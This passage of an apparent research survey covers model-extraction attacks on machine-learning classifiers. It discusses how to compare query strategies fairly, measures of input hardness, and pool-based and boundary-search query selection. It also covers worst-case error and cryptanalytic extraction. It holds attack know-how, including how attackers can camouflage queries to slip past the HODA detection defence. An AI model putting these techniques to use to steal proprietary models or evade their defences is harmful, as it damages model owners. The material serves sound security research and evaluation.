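The rankings gave no average advantage, although they look like the most revealing part of an explanation. The bin edges helped, but the fourth row shows that they revealed almost nothing about the target. By default, LIME puts the edges at the quartiles of the data the service used to set LIME up. An attacker can get much the same edges by calculating quartiles from a similar sample. On one dataset, a single record per class was enough to match most of the gain. An end-to-end test would have shown that explanations help to steal models, and readers could reasonably have concluded that explanations leak the model.

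The attacker does need suitable data for this. When Magara and colleagues limited the attacker to records from 6 of 17 classes, or 4 of 10, the service's edges were better in all eight cases they tested, by 5.41 points on average.

The last two rows concern the sampling strategy. The paper's own attack, CUTPURSE, uses home-made bin edges and adds two kinds of query: records unlike those already in the collection, and records found by searching between two records that the target labels differently. The comparison keeps these edges fixed and adds both kinds of query together, within the same budget.

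The paper reports no intervals for these two effects, but the spread of the differences across pairs in its results table gives roughly +3 to +9 points for continuous features and −4 to +1 for categorical ones. So the gain looks real, but the loss could be chance. Magara and colleagues did not design the method for categorical data, where the order of the bins is arbitrary.

On continuous data, CUTPURSE beats Autolycus by 16.3 points if the service withholds its bin edges. About 10.5 of those points come from switching to random features and bin edges made by the attacker, and only 5.9 come from the diverse and boundary queries, so crediting the new queries with the whole gap would greatly overstate their effect.

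Even this study has a comparison in which two things change. CUTPURSE adjusts its step size to each feature, while the published Autolycus always moves by one unit. Against Autolycus with its bin edges, CUTPURSE leads by 6.93 points on continuous data. When Magara and colleagues gave both attacks the same step rule, CUTPURSE still led, by 5.48 points with adjusted steps and 3.96 with unit steps. Some of the original lead may well have come from the difference in step size.

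The intervals also need some care because the 30 pairs come from only six datasets. On one of them, a table of crops and growing conditions, the bin edges gained 28 points on average. Without it, the average effect falls from +6.66 to about +2.3. None of the targets was a neural network, so the effect sizes may not carry over to neural networks, but an experimenter can use the same design to compare sampling strategies on them.

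### Random seeds and the best of several runs

The random seed determines the surrogate's starting weights, the order of its training examples, and often the attacker's first queries. With a different seed, the same strategy gives a different surrogate and a different score.

*Attackers Can Do Better* reports its scores without any measure of this spread, and some of them suggest that it matters. With artificial images and a pre-trained target, randomly chosen queries gave 72.14% fidelity at 5,000 queries and 69.16% at 20,000. The 15,000 extra answers are unlikely to have made the surrogate worse. Active learning scored 73.62% at 20,000 queries, which is 4.46 points above random choice at the same budget but only about 1.5 points above random choice at 5,000. Part of the reported gain may therefore be due to a bad run for random choice.

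Zhao and colleagues ran every attack with three seeds and reported the standard deviations, some of which are very large. On the graph of products, at a tenth of the full budget, Realistic averaged 67.9% with a standard deviation of 45.4 points. Three percentages can only have that average and spread if one is about 16% or lower and the other two are about 88% or higher, so Realistic succeeded twice and failed almost completely once. MEA0 had nearly the same average, 67.3%, but was consistently mediocre, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

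Reporting only each attack's best run would have hidden the failure. The Realistic attack would have scored at least 94% and MEA0 at most about 72%, a gap of more than 20 points between two attacks with nearly the same average.

The original evaluation of Autolycus, which Magara and colleagues corrected, trained several surrogates on the same answers and reported the one that agreed best with the target on the test set. This inflates the score because the surrogate is chosen by the same number that the paper reports. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of ten is on average $1.54\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of twenty $1.87\sigma$.

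Reporting only the best run also favors unstable methods. If two hypothetical strategies both produce surrogates with an average fidelity of 80%, but with standard deviations of 1 and 4 points, their best of ten runs would score about 81.5% and 86.2%.

Magara and colleagues instead report the mean of all the surrogates. They train 20 for each decision tree, 10 for each random forest and one for each of the other models, so reporting the best surrogate would also have inflated the scores of some model types and not others. A real attacker may train ten surrogates and keep one, but has to choose it without seeing the test set. If the attack includes this choice, every strategy should be allowed to make it, and the queries used for validation should count toward that strategy's budget.

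Choosing the best strategy after seeing the results has the same effect. When *Attackers Can Do Better* compares its attack on artificial images with earlier work, it reports the scores of active learning at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries, but at 5,000 it reports the score of a different strategy that did better there. The comparison therefore shows the best result of several strategies, which is better than an attacker could expect from one chosen in advance.

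### The smallest difference worth reporting

How large must a gap be before it says anything about the strategies? Suppose an experimenter runs both strategies $R$ times, each time giving both the same target, starting inputs and seed. Let $s_D$ be the standard deviation of the $R$ differences in fidelity. The average difference is distinguishable from zero, at the usual 95% level, only if it is larger than

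$$\delta_{\text{runs}} = t_{R-1}\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $t_{R-1}$ is a number from Student's $t$ distribution that allows for estimating $s_D$ from a few runs. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten.

| Paired runs | Smallest difference if $s_D$ = 1 point | If $s_D$ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Three runs, a common choice, are enough only for large effects or very stable training. In the benchmark of graph attacks, MEA0 beat a related attack, MEA5, by 67.3% to 65.6% at the budget mentioned above. If the runs are treated as unpaired, the reported standard deviations imply that the gap would have to be more than 11 points to be distinguishable from noise. Zhao and colleagues used the same seeds for every attack, so the differences between attacks on each seed might allow a more sensitive test.

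Pairing helps because whatever affects both strategies equally cancels out. If each strategy's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, then $s_D$ is 1.9 points. Without pairing it would be 4.2, and the experimenter would need about five times as many runs for the same precision.

More runs do not remove the error that comes from a limited test set. Let $N$ be the number of test inputs and $d$ the share of them on which exactly one of the two surrogates agrees with the target. A cautious estimate of the smallest difference that the test set can show is

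$$\delta_{\text{test}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment with pictures of clothes, the surrogates disagreed with the target on 6.6% of test pictures. Two surrogates with that disagreement rate can differ in whether they match the target on at most 13.2% of the pictures, so $d$ is at most 13.2%. With 10,000 test pictures, $\delta_{\text{test}}$ is then at most 0.7 points. But one of the datasets in *CUTPURSE* has only 85 test records, so a single disagreement changes fidelity by 1.18 points. If $d$ is 10%, $\delta_{\text{test}}$ is 6.7 points, and Magara and colleagues rightly decline to interpret small effects on that dataset.

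If every run uses the same test set, the two errors combine as

$$\delta = \sqrt{\delta_{\text{runs}}^2 + \delta_{\text{test}}^2}.$$

With five paired runs, an $s_D$ of 1 point and the 10,000 pictures, $\delta$ is about 1.4 points. (If each run has its own test set, as in *CUTPURSE*, $s_D$ already includes both errors and $\delta_{\text{runs}}$ is enough.) Most of the gains on real images listed at the start of this section are smaller.

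A gap below $\delta$ is too small for the experiment to distinguish the strategies, which may still differ in quality. Even a true difference of exactly $\delta$ will go undetected about half the time, so it is wise to plan for a $\delta$ well below the effect one hopes to find. Comparing many strategies requires a stricter test. Twelve attacks form 66 pairs, and about three of those would appear significantly different at the 95% level by chance even if all twelve attacks were equally good. Magara and colleagues adjust for this when they count the individual pairs in which a change helped.

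How far a result generalizes also depends on what varies between runs. If only the seeds change and the target stays fixed, the runs show whether a strategy is better against that target. To show that it is better against targets of that kind, the experimenter also has to retrain the target. A claim about neural networks in general requires several datasets and architectures.

### A checklist for a controlled comparison

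1. Give every strategy the same starting inputs and the same pool or generator to draw from. Check the pool for overlap with the target's training and test data.
2. Attack the same trained targets, and publish their accuracy and whether they were pre-trained.
3. Return the same kind of answer to every strategy, with the same number of digits.
4. When the queries are finished, train a new surrogate on each strategy's answers, with the same architecture, starting weights and training method.
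5. Allow every strategy the same number of tuning trials, and charge any queries they use to its budget.
6. Report computing time. If it differs greatly, let the cheaper strategy use the spare time.
7. Include random choice from the same pool as a baseline, and a surrogate that has made no queries.
8. If a strategy has several parts, add them one at a time.
9. Make at least five paired runs, and more if training is unstable. Publish the mean, the spread and any failed runs.
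10. Estimate $\delta$ from a few trial runs before the main experiment, and describe any smaller gap as undetected.

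## What makes an input region hard or easy

When everything else is equal, query strategies differ only in which inputs they send. Researchers often describe this as a choice between hard and easy regions of the input space, but they measure difficulty in at least six ways, and an input can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

### Six measures

The most direct measure is the surrogate's loss, which shows how badly the surrogate predicts the target's answer. If the target returns only a label $f(x)$, and $\hat p_k(x)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$, the loss is

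$$\ell(x) = -\ln \hat p_{f(x)}(x).$$

A surrogate that assigns 99% probability to the target's label has a loss of 0.01, and one that assigns it 1% has a loss of 4.6. The attacker can't compute the loss without the target's answer, so it has to query an input to find out whether the query was useful. At best, it can use past losses to guess which inputs to query next.

If the target returns probabilities $p_k(x)$, the usual loss is $-\sum_k p_k \ln \hat p_k$, where $\hat p_k$ are the surrogate's probabilities. This loss stays above zero even for a perfect surrogate. For example, it is 0.69 where the target is split evenly between two classes. Subtracting the target's own entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, makes a perfect surrogate's loss zero. Without that correction, some inputs are counted as hard even though the surrogate already matches the target on them.

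Low confidence is easier for an attacker to use. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, list three common scores. With $\hat p_{(1)}$ and $\hat p_{(2)}$ for the surrogate's highest and second-highest probabilities, they are

$$\text{least confidence} = 1-\hat p_{(1)}, \qquad \text{margin} = \hat p_{(1)}-\hat p_{(2)}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k.$$

An input is harder when its margin is smaller, or when its least-confidence score or entropy is higher. These three measures rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are ten. Suppose the surrogate gives one image 50% for cat and 50% for dog, and another 40% for cat and about 6.7% for each of the nine other classes. The first image is harder by margin (0 against 0.33), but the second is harder by least confidence (0.60 against 0.50) and entropy (1.99 against 0.69).

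Researchers often treat low confidence as a sign that an input is close to the decision boundary, but they can also measure the distance directly, as the smallest change to the input that changes its label. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (Wen, Backes and Zhang, 2024) estimates this distance by altering an image in small steps until the network classifies it differently. This method requires gradients, so an attacker can use it only on the surrogate.

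A network's training history provides another measure. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, save a copy of the target after each epoch, meaning each pass through the training data. If $f^0, \dots, f^{m-1}$ are the saved copies, the hardness degree of $x$ is

$$\phi(x) = \min\{h : f^j(x) = f^{m-1}(x) \text{ for all } j \ge h\},$$

the point after which the predicted label never changes again. If five saved copies answer cat, dog, dog, cat, cat, the degree is 3. The true label plays no part, but the measure does track mistakes. For one CIFAR-10 classifier trained for 100 epochs, 40.65% of test images settled in the first ten epochs, and the finished network got 99.88% of those right. Another 7.4% settled only in the last ten, and it got about 55% of those right.

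The attacker has no saved copies of the target and so can't compute its hardness degrees, but may be able to estimate them with a stand-in model. Hardness degrees correlated at 0.77 to 0.78 between separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, and at 0.69 to 0.71 between CIFAR-100 classifiers. But the classifiers in each comparison shared a training set. An attacker with different data should expect a lower correlation, since Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also found that most CIFAR-10 images are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier but few are easy for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

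Data value measures how much an example helps when one trains on it. Let $D$ be a pool of $N$ labelled examples and $U(S)$ the validation accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$. The leave-one-out value of an example $z$ is $U(D) - U(D\setminus\{z\})$. This undervalues duplicates: if an image appears twice, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so both seem worthless. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the gain from $z$ over subsets of every size:

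$$v(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{z\}) - U(S)\big].$$

Calculating exact Shapley values would require training on the order of $2^N$ models. Wen and colleagues approximate them with KNN-Shapley, which replaces the network with a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar examples.

Wen and colleagues found that, on average, high-value images had lower loss and lay farther from the decision boundary. The relation holds for groups of images and is weak for individual ones. Still, anyone who uses "hard" to mean "valuable" will often be describing inputs that are easy by the other measures.

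The last measure is closeness to a point where a ReLU unit switches on or off. For a first-layer unit with incoming weights $w_j$ and constant $b_j$, the distance from $x$ is

$$\frac{|w_j \cdot x + b_j|}{\lVert w_j \rVert},$$

and the measure takes the smallest distance over all units. (For deeper units, a similar formula holds as long as no earlier unit switches on the way.) Switching points need not lie near a decision boundary. Take a network with one input and the score $\text{ReLU}(x) - 1$, which predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Its unit switches at $x=0$, but its label changes at $x=1$. Below zero the score is always −1, so confidence gives no hint that a switching point is near.

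An attacker who sees precise raw scores can find these points with few queries. If a stretch of line has a single crease, the attacker makes two queries close together at each end. Each pair gives a straight line, and the crease is where the two lines cross. The attacker checks the result with a fifth query at that point and, if the check fails, splits the stretch and tries again.

An attacker who sees only labels has to look for bends in the decision boundary. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains that walking along the boundary to find them is difficult because small errors in the boundary's estimated direction look like bends, and the attacker doesn't know how far away the next real one is. According to the paper, earlier demonstrations of this method either used access to the inside of the network or attacked a network built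 to make the job easier, so it remained unclear how many queries the method would need in practice on ordinary trained networks.

The table compares what the measures require.

| Measure | An evaluator with full access needs | An attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | the answers of both models | one query per input |
| Low confidence | the model's probabilities | no queries on the surrogate; one per input on a target that returns probabilities |
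| Distance to the boundary | the model's gradients | no queries on the surrogate; a search with several queries on the target |
| Hardness degree | saved copies from training | impossible for the target; no queries on a stand-in |
| Data value | a labelled pool and a validation set | no queries if the pool has labels; otherwise one per input in the pool |
| Closeness to a switching point | the weights | a few queries per point with raw scores; unclear with labels |

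### Three awkward inputs

Suppose the surrogate gives each of ten classes 10% for a picture of random pixels. The prediction has maximum entropy, and the loss will be 2.30 whatever label the target returns. An attacker who selects uncertain inputs would query this image first. It would probably rank near the bottom by data value, since images from outside the task's distribution can even have negative values. Its hardness degree could be high or low, because a network's predictions on noise may keep changing until the end of training, or the network may classify all noise as "frog" from the first epoch. Whether the query is wasted depends on the attacker's goal. The label probably reveals little about cats and dogs, but functional equivalence requires the surrogate to match the target on noise too.

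Suppose a dataset labels a clear photograph of a cat as "dog". If the target never trained on the image, it will answer "cat", and the wrong label will not affect the surrogate's loss, the confidence or the hardness degree. Only a data value computed from the dataset's labels will flag the image as harmful. If the target did train on the image and memorised the mistake, it will answer "dog". A surrogate that is 99% sure of "cat" then has a loss of at least 4.6, but an attacker looking for uncertain inputs would never choose the image because the surrogate is so confident. The hardness degree would probably be high, since a network tends to learn the typical pattern before the exception.

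An ordinary image near a boundary can be hard by one measure and easy by others. For example, the target might assign an image of a dog that looks a little like a cat probabilities of 52% for "dog" and 47% for "cat", while the surrogate assigns 97% to "dog". The image is then hard by the target's confidence and easy by the surrogate's. If the target returns only labels, the image is also easy by the surrogate's loss. Its hardness degree may be zero if every saved copy already classified it as "dog".

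Many ordinary photographs lie near a boundary when distance is measured in pixel values. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues made adversarial examples with PGD, a standard method, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. When such a change alters the label, a boundary lies between the original and altered images, so both are close to it. Yet almost none of the PGD images had a high hardness degree, which shows that being close to a boundary is different from settling late.

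### Choosing from a pool

In each round of entropy or margin selection, the attacker scores every image in the pool with the current surrogate and sends the most uncertain ones to the target. The scoring uses no queries, but the early surrogate can be a poor guide, and Karmakar and Basu observed that results from entropy selection often varied a lot. The most uncertain images may also be near-duplicates, so the attacker uses several queries to get much the same answer.

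K-centre selection ignores difficulty and aims for coverage. It looks for a set $S$ of queries that makes

$$\max_{x \in \text{pool}}\ \min_{s \in S}\ d(x,s)$$

as small as possible, so that no image in the pool is far from a queried one. In practice, the attacker can keep adding the image farthest from all those chosen so far. The distance $d$ usually compares the surrogate's internal representations of the images, because pixel distances say little about content. Coverage prevents duplicates, but an outlier such as the noise image is attractive here too, being far from everything else.

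Marich, Karmakar and Basu's own method, combines uncertainty, diversity and loss. It works with targets that return only labels, and each round has these steps:

1. Score the pool with the surrogate and keep the $B$ images with the highest entropy.
2. For each of these, compute how the entropy would change if the image changed slightly. Group the images by these gradients and keep a share $\gamma_1$ that lies close to the centres of the groups.
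3. Among the images already queried, find those with the highest surrogate loss. Of the remaining candidates, keep a share $\gamma_2$ that is most similar to them.
4. Query these candidates and continue training the surrogate.

With $B=1{,}000$ and both shares at one half, 250 images per round would reach the target model. Because loss is unknown before a query, the third step assumes that images similar to past failures will also be failures. This may undo some of the diversity from the second step, because it pulls the queries towards a few old ones.

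Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random choice, k-centre, least-confidence, margin and entropy selection at equal query budgets. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy and includes only the best of the five other strategies in each row.

| Target | Pool | Queries | Marich | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | handwritten letters | 1,863 | 73.98% | 52.60% |
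| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 81.06% | 77.93% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | handwritten letters | 6,317 | 86.83% | 82.51% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 56.11% | 40.66% |
| BERT, news topics | other news articles | 1,070 | 87.01% | 76.41% |

The paper's running text gives different figures for the second and fourth rows, but Marich leads in those too. Marich beat the best of five rivals every time, which is good evidence for the method as a whole. One of those rivals, entropy selection, is also Marich's first step, so the later steps probably contribute something, though we can't tell from these figures which ones.

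The first two rows also show how much the pool matters. For the same target, switching from letters to photographs raised the best rival's accuracy by 25 points with about half the queries. Marich's lead over its rivals was less than 25 points in every row.

Karmakar and Basu did not compare Marich with ActiveThief, a 2020 attack by Pal and colleagues that also applies active learning to public images. They left it out because it relies on the target's full list of probabilities. They also note that it needs 10,000 queries to start, more than any budget in the table.

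### Searching for the boundary

An attacker who can make up inputs can search for good ones instead of relying on a pool to contain them. Line search starts from two inputs with different labels, queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and then repeats. Ten queries narrow the gap to 1/1,024 of its original length. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) points out that, with limited numerical precision, the search usually ends close to the boundary rather than exactly on it.

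Finding a single threshold on a line is the simplest case of active learning. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* explains that a learner needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ random examples to find the threshold with error at most $\varepsilon$, but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ if it can choose the examples. For an error of 0.001, that is about 1,000 random examples or 10 chosen ones.

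The paper states the resemblance as a general result. Suppose an active learner can invent its own inputs, and for every target in some class of models it reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $q$ queries. Then there is an extraction attack on that class with the same budget, error and probability of success, because the attacker can run the learner and let the target supply the labels. But the attacker has to know the class, and a guarantee for straight boundaries doesn't apply to a deep network, whose boundary may bend in thousands of places. A line search finds one point on that boundary. At ten queries per point, a budget of 1,000 yields about 100 boundary points, while an attacker who uses the surrogate to select uncertain inputs gets answers at 1,000 different places.

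*Exploring Connections* describes a version of Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive strategy that finds new inputs by line search, which uses a query for every halving step. The replacement draws random points, scores them with the surrogate, queries only the one nearest the surrogate's boundary and retrains. Most of the searching then happens on the surrogate, which uses no queries. For kernel SVMs, an older kind of classifier that can have curved boundaries, the paper reports improvements of 5 to 224 times.

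Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, apply the same idea to an attacker without real images. They argue that earlier generators made images the surrogate already classified with high confidence. The target usually gave the same label, so the surrogate improved little from training on it. They therefore add two terms to the generator's loss. The boundary term is the variance of the surrogate's class scores, which is small when the scores are similar across classes. The spread term favors images that differ from one another. They also flip and rotate images that both models classify the same way, and train the surrogate on the altered copies without querying the target again.

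They then tested these parts separately on CIFAR-10.

| Parts in use | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Boundary term | 23.1% |
| Spread term | 40.8% |
| Boundary and spread terms | 38.8% |
| Spread term and altered copies | 41.9% |
| All three | 43.8% |

The boundary term does badly alone because the variance is smallest where all ten classes tie, so the generator concentrates its images there, away from the long boundaries between pairs of classes. Adding the boundary term to the spread term lowers accuracy by 2.0 points without the altered copies and raises it by 1.9 points with them. Each is a single figure without a measure of variation, so both changes could be due to chance. Variety seems to contribute most to the method's accuracy, although the method's stated aim is to get close to the boundary.

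(Their main comparison has unequal budgets, which count against their own method. On CIFAR-10 it used 30,000 queries and reached 43.86%, while the best rival used 50,000 and reached 39.45%.)

### When easy queries win

Wen and colleagues ranked images by KNN-Shapley value, a measure of data value, and queried the target with either the most or the least valuable ones, at budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. With 1,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 target, the surrogate reached 53.77% accuracy using high-value images and 33.29% using low-value ones. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 19.25% and 9.25%. Class balance doesn't explain the gap, since both sets of CIFAR-10 queries were spread almost evenly over the ten classes.

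Images that tend to be easy, by loss and by distance to the boundary, were much better queries than images that tend to be hard. This is weaker evidence against uncertainty selection than it seems, because the experiment compares the two ends of a ranking. The hard end may contain many mislabelled or odd images, and the figures don't show how far the easy end would beat random choice. The experiment also measures accuracy, so it can't show which images best reveal the target's own mistakes. The best region may also depend on the budget, if a surrogate has to learn the typical cases before the exceptions are useful.

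The ranking also relies on dataset labels that aren't counted in the 1,000-query budget. An attacker can approximate the ranking with a smaller labelled sample, since values that Wen and colleagues computed from 10,000 images correlated at 0.957 with values from the full dataset. But an attacker with 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images could train on them directly and would hardly need the target model to get an accurate classifier.

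An image's value also depends on the other images in the dataset and on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed the 10,000 most valuable CIFAR-10 images and recomputed the values of the rest, 99.14% of the next 10,000 became more valuable. The advantage of high-value images disappeared when the team queried a CIFAR-10 target with faces or TinyImageNet images ranked by their value for their own tasks.

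The attacks in *HODA* also suggest that difficulty alone is a poor guide. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave four attacks 50,000 queries each on a CIFAR-10 target that returned probabilities. Two sent random photographs from other datasets and reached 81.36% and 80.18% fidelity. The other two started from 500 real images and altered them step by step, much like the Papernot strategy described earlier, and reached 41.16% and 43.63%. All four sent mostly inputs of medium or high hardness degree, so hardness can't explain the gap of about 40 points, which is probably due to the variety of the photographs.

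Hard queries also make an attacker easier to detect. The HODA defence records the hardness degrees of a customer's queries and raises an alarm if their distribution differs too much from that of ordinary images. With eleven saved copies of the target, it caught every simulated attacker after 100 queries and flagged only about 0.02% of simulated ordinary users. Those users drew their images from the target's own test set, which makes them unusually easy to recognise as ordinary. When simulated users sent photographs of the same classes from another dataset, HODA flagged 5.27% of them.

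An attacker can hide its queries among ordinary images, but if 90% of the queries are camouflage, the attack needs ten times as many. Two strategies with the same nominal budget may therefore get different numbers of useful answers from a service that tries to detect attacks.

### Testing on hard inputs

An input's hardness as a test question is separate from its value as a query. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues split the test images into ten groups by hardness degree and measured each surrogate's fidelity in every group. For all the attacks, fidelity fell as hardness rose. This doesn't show that more queries on hard images would have improved the surrogates, because the experiment never varied the hardness of the queries while holding everything else fixed.

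Part of the fall in fidelity is related to the target's mistakes. The surrogates copied these mistakes badly, as in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, and they are most common in the hardest groups. Reporting fidelity separately for the target's right and wrong answers within each group would show whether its answers on hard images are difficult to copy even when they are correct.

Average fidelity can easily hide a gain on hard inputs. It is a weighted sum,

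$$F = \sum_g w_g F_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of test images in group $g$ and $F_g$ the fidelity there. With the shares given earlier for one CIFAR-10 classifier, raising fidelity by ten points in the hardest group adds only 0.74 points to the total. Losing two points in the easiest group takes away 0.81. A strategy could make the copy much better in the region it was designed for and still lose the comparison.

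A better test trains one surrogate on easy queries and another on hard ones, with the same budget, and measures each on both easy and hard test inputs. The experimenter should use the target, or a model that takes no part in the comparison, to decide which inputs are easy and which are hard. If "hard" instead means the test inputs on which strategy A's surrogate has the highest loss, A will look bad on them however well it chose its queries, because those inputs were selected for its surrogate's errors.

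## Average error and worst-case error

A surrogate may match the target on nearly every input and still be badly wrong on a few. Whether it counts as a good copy depends on whether the experimenter compares the networks' outputs or their parameters, and on whether the differences are summarised by their mean or their maximum. These two choices are easy to confuse because "mean error" can refer to an average over inputs or over weights, and "maximum error" to the worst input or the worst weight.

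### Errors in outputs

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far a surrogate's outputs are from the target's with two formulas. The test error is the average distance over a test set $D$, and the uniform error is the average over a set $U$ of inputs drawn at random from the whole input space:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big), \qquad R_{\text{unif}} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big).$$

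Here $d$ is the distance between two answers. For labels it is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't, so $1 - R_{\text{test}}$ is the fidelity. For probabilities it is half the sum of the absolute differences.

The name "uniform error" is slightly misleading. It refers to the mean error over inputs drawn uniformly at random, but mathematicians usually use "uniform" for the error on the worst input.

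Average error on test inputs can differ considerably from average error on random inputs. When Tramèr and colleagues used 1,112 queries to attack a small neural network, the surrogate's output differed from the network's on 1.8% of test inputs and 5.7% of random ones. With 11,125 queries, the figures were 0.04% and 0.01%.

The maximum error is

$$\max_{x}\, \big|f(x) - \hat f(x)\big|.$$

Worst-case error is informative for scores but nearly useless for labels, because a single disagreement anywhere makes it 1. Pei and colleagues, whose targets return only labels, define error as the probability that the two models' labels differ, so they measure only average error.

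In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use a definition that lies between the two. Two networks are $(\varepsilon, \xi)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ of inputs if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\Big[\big|f(x) - \hat f(x)\big| \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \xi.$$

(The paper writes $\delta$ for $\xi$.) In words, the outputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most a fraction $\xi$ of the inputs. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies this is the $(1-\xi)$ quantile of the error, so $\xi = 0.01$ gives the 99% quantile and $\xi = 0$ gives the maximum.

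The set $S$ has to be bounded. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so if two networks have slopes 1 and 1.001, they can be 0.001 apart at $x = 1$ and 1,000 apart at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$. A maximum error means little unless the paper also states $S$.

An attacker who sees only labels can't learn the scale of the scores, because multiplying them all by a positive number leaves every label unchanged. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* therefore allows the copy's outputs to differ from the target's by a fixed positive factor. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), which also covers targets that return only labels, sets $\xi = 0$, so the goal is to bound the maximum error.

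Testing alone can't give an upper bound on the worst-case error. The largest error on a test set is at most the largest error on the whole domain, and testing more inputs can only raise it. Testing random inputs does limit how common larger errors are, though not how large they can be. If the largest error on $N$ random inputs is $\varepsilon$, then with 95% confidence at most about $3/N$ of all inputs have a larger error, because $(1-3/N)^N \approx 0.05$.

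Carlini and colleagues drew a billion inputs for each network and took the largest difference as their $\varepsilon$ for $\xi = 10^{-9}$. By the same calculation, a sample of this size gives 95% confidence for $\xi = 3 \times 10^{-9}$ but only 63% for $\xi = 10^{-9}$.

Even an evaluator who has the weights of both networks may be unable to calculate the maximum error. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They construct two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a subset-sum puzzle, which involves picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Finding an input on which the networks differ is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

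### A spike that the queries miss

Suppose the target takes one number between 0 and 1. It returns zero everywhere except on a stretch of width 0.001, where its output rises in a straight line to 1 and falls back again. If the stretch begins at $a$, three ReLU units are enough to compute this:

$$f(x) = 2000\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-a-0.0005) + \text{ReLU}(x-a-0.001)\big].$$

Surrogate A returns zero everywhere. Its mean error is the area of the triangle, $\tfrac12 \times 0.001 \times 1 = 0.0005$, and its maximum error is 1.

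An attacker could easily end up with surrogate A. The probability that 1,000 random queries all miss the spike is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. If they do, every answer is zero and surrogate A fits the answers perfectly. A test set of 1,000 random inputs would also have a 0.37 probability of missing the spike, in which case it would show no error.

Surrogate B reproduces the spike but is 0.001 too high everywhere.

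| Measure of output error | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0.001 | A |
| Mean | 0.0005 | 0.001 | A |
| Root mean square | 0.018 | 0.001 | B |
| 99.9% quantile | 0 | 0.001 | A |
| 99.99% quantile | 0.9 | 0.001 | B |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.001 | B |

The mean and maximum errors can rank two surrogates in opposite orders when one has small errors everywhere and the other has large errors only in a small region. In this case, the root mean square gives the same ranking as the maximum because squaring gives large errors more weight.

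In one dimension, the attacker can avoid the problem by spacing queries evenly. A thousand queries, 0.001 apart, would almost certainly put one on the spike, and a few more would find its edges. This becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. In ten dimensions, a bump that fits into a cube with sides of 0.1 is a hundred times as wide as the spike but occupies only $10^{-10}$ of the space. A grid fine enough to find it has ten billion points. If the bump's height is at most 1, a surrogate that misses it has a mean error below $10^{-10}$.

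Jagielski and colleagues give a version for inputs with a limited number of values. If each feature can take $p$ values, a network with layers $3k$ units wide can return zero on all but a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the inputs. In the worst case, an attacker needs about $p^k$ queries to find the rest, even if the target returns raw scores. One such network uses three units per feature, as above, to make a spike along each of $k$ features. The sum of the spikes exceeds $k-1$ only where all of them are close to their peaks, and one more ReLU unit sets the output to zero everywhere else. For images with 256 values per pixel, $k = 3$ requires about 17 million queries, and $k = 10$ about $10^{24}$.

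### How many queries a guarantee takes

These targets were built to be difficult, but the argument extends to whole classes of networks. Suppose the attacker knows that the target's slope never exceeds $K$. A spike of height $\varepsilon$ then has to be at least $2\varepsilon/K$ wide, so a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of 1 has roughly

$$\left(\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

separate places where it could be. With fewer queries than that, at least one place remains unexplored. A flat target and a target with a spike in that place would have given exactly the same answers, so the attacker builds the same surrogate for both, and it is wrong by at least $\varepsilon/2$ for one of them. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help. As long as every answer is zero, an adaptive strategy makes the same choices whether the spike is there or not.

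Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their attacker knows that the target is a ReLU network with $L \ge 3$ layers up to $3d$ units wide, and that no weight is larger than $c$. The attacker gets exact numerical outputs, may choose queries adaptively and at random, and has unlimited computing power. To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every input in the unit cube, for every network in this class, the number of queries $m$ must satisfy

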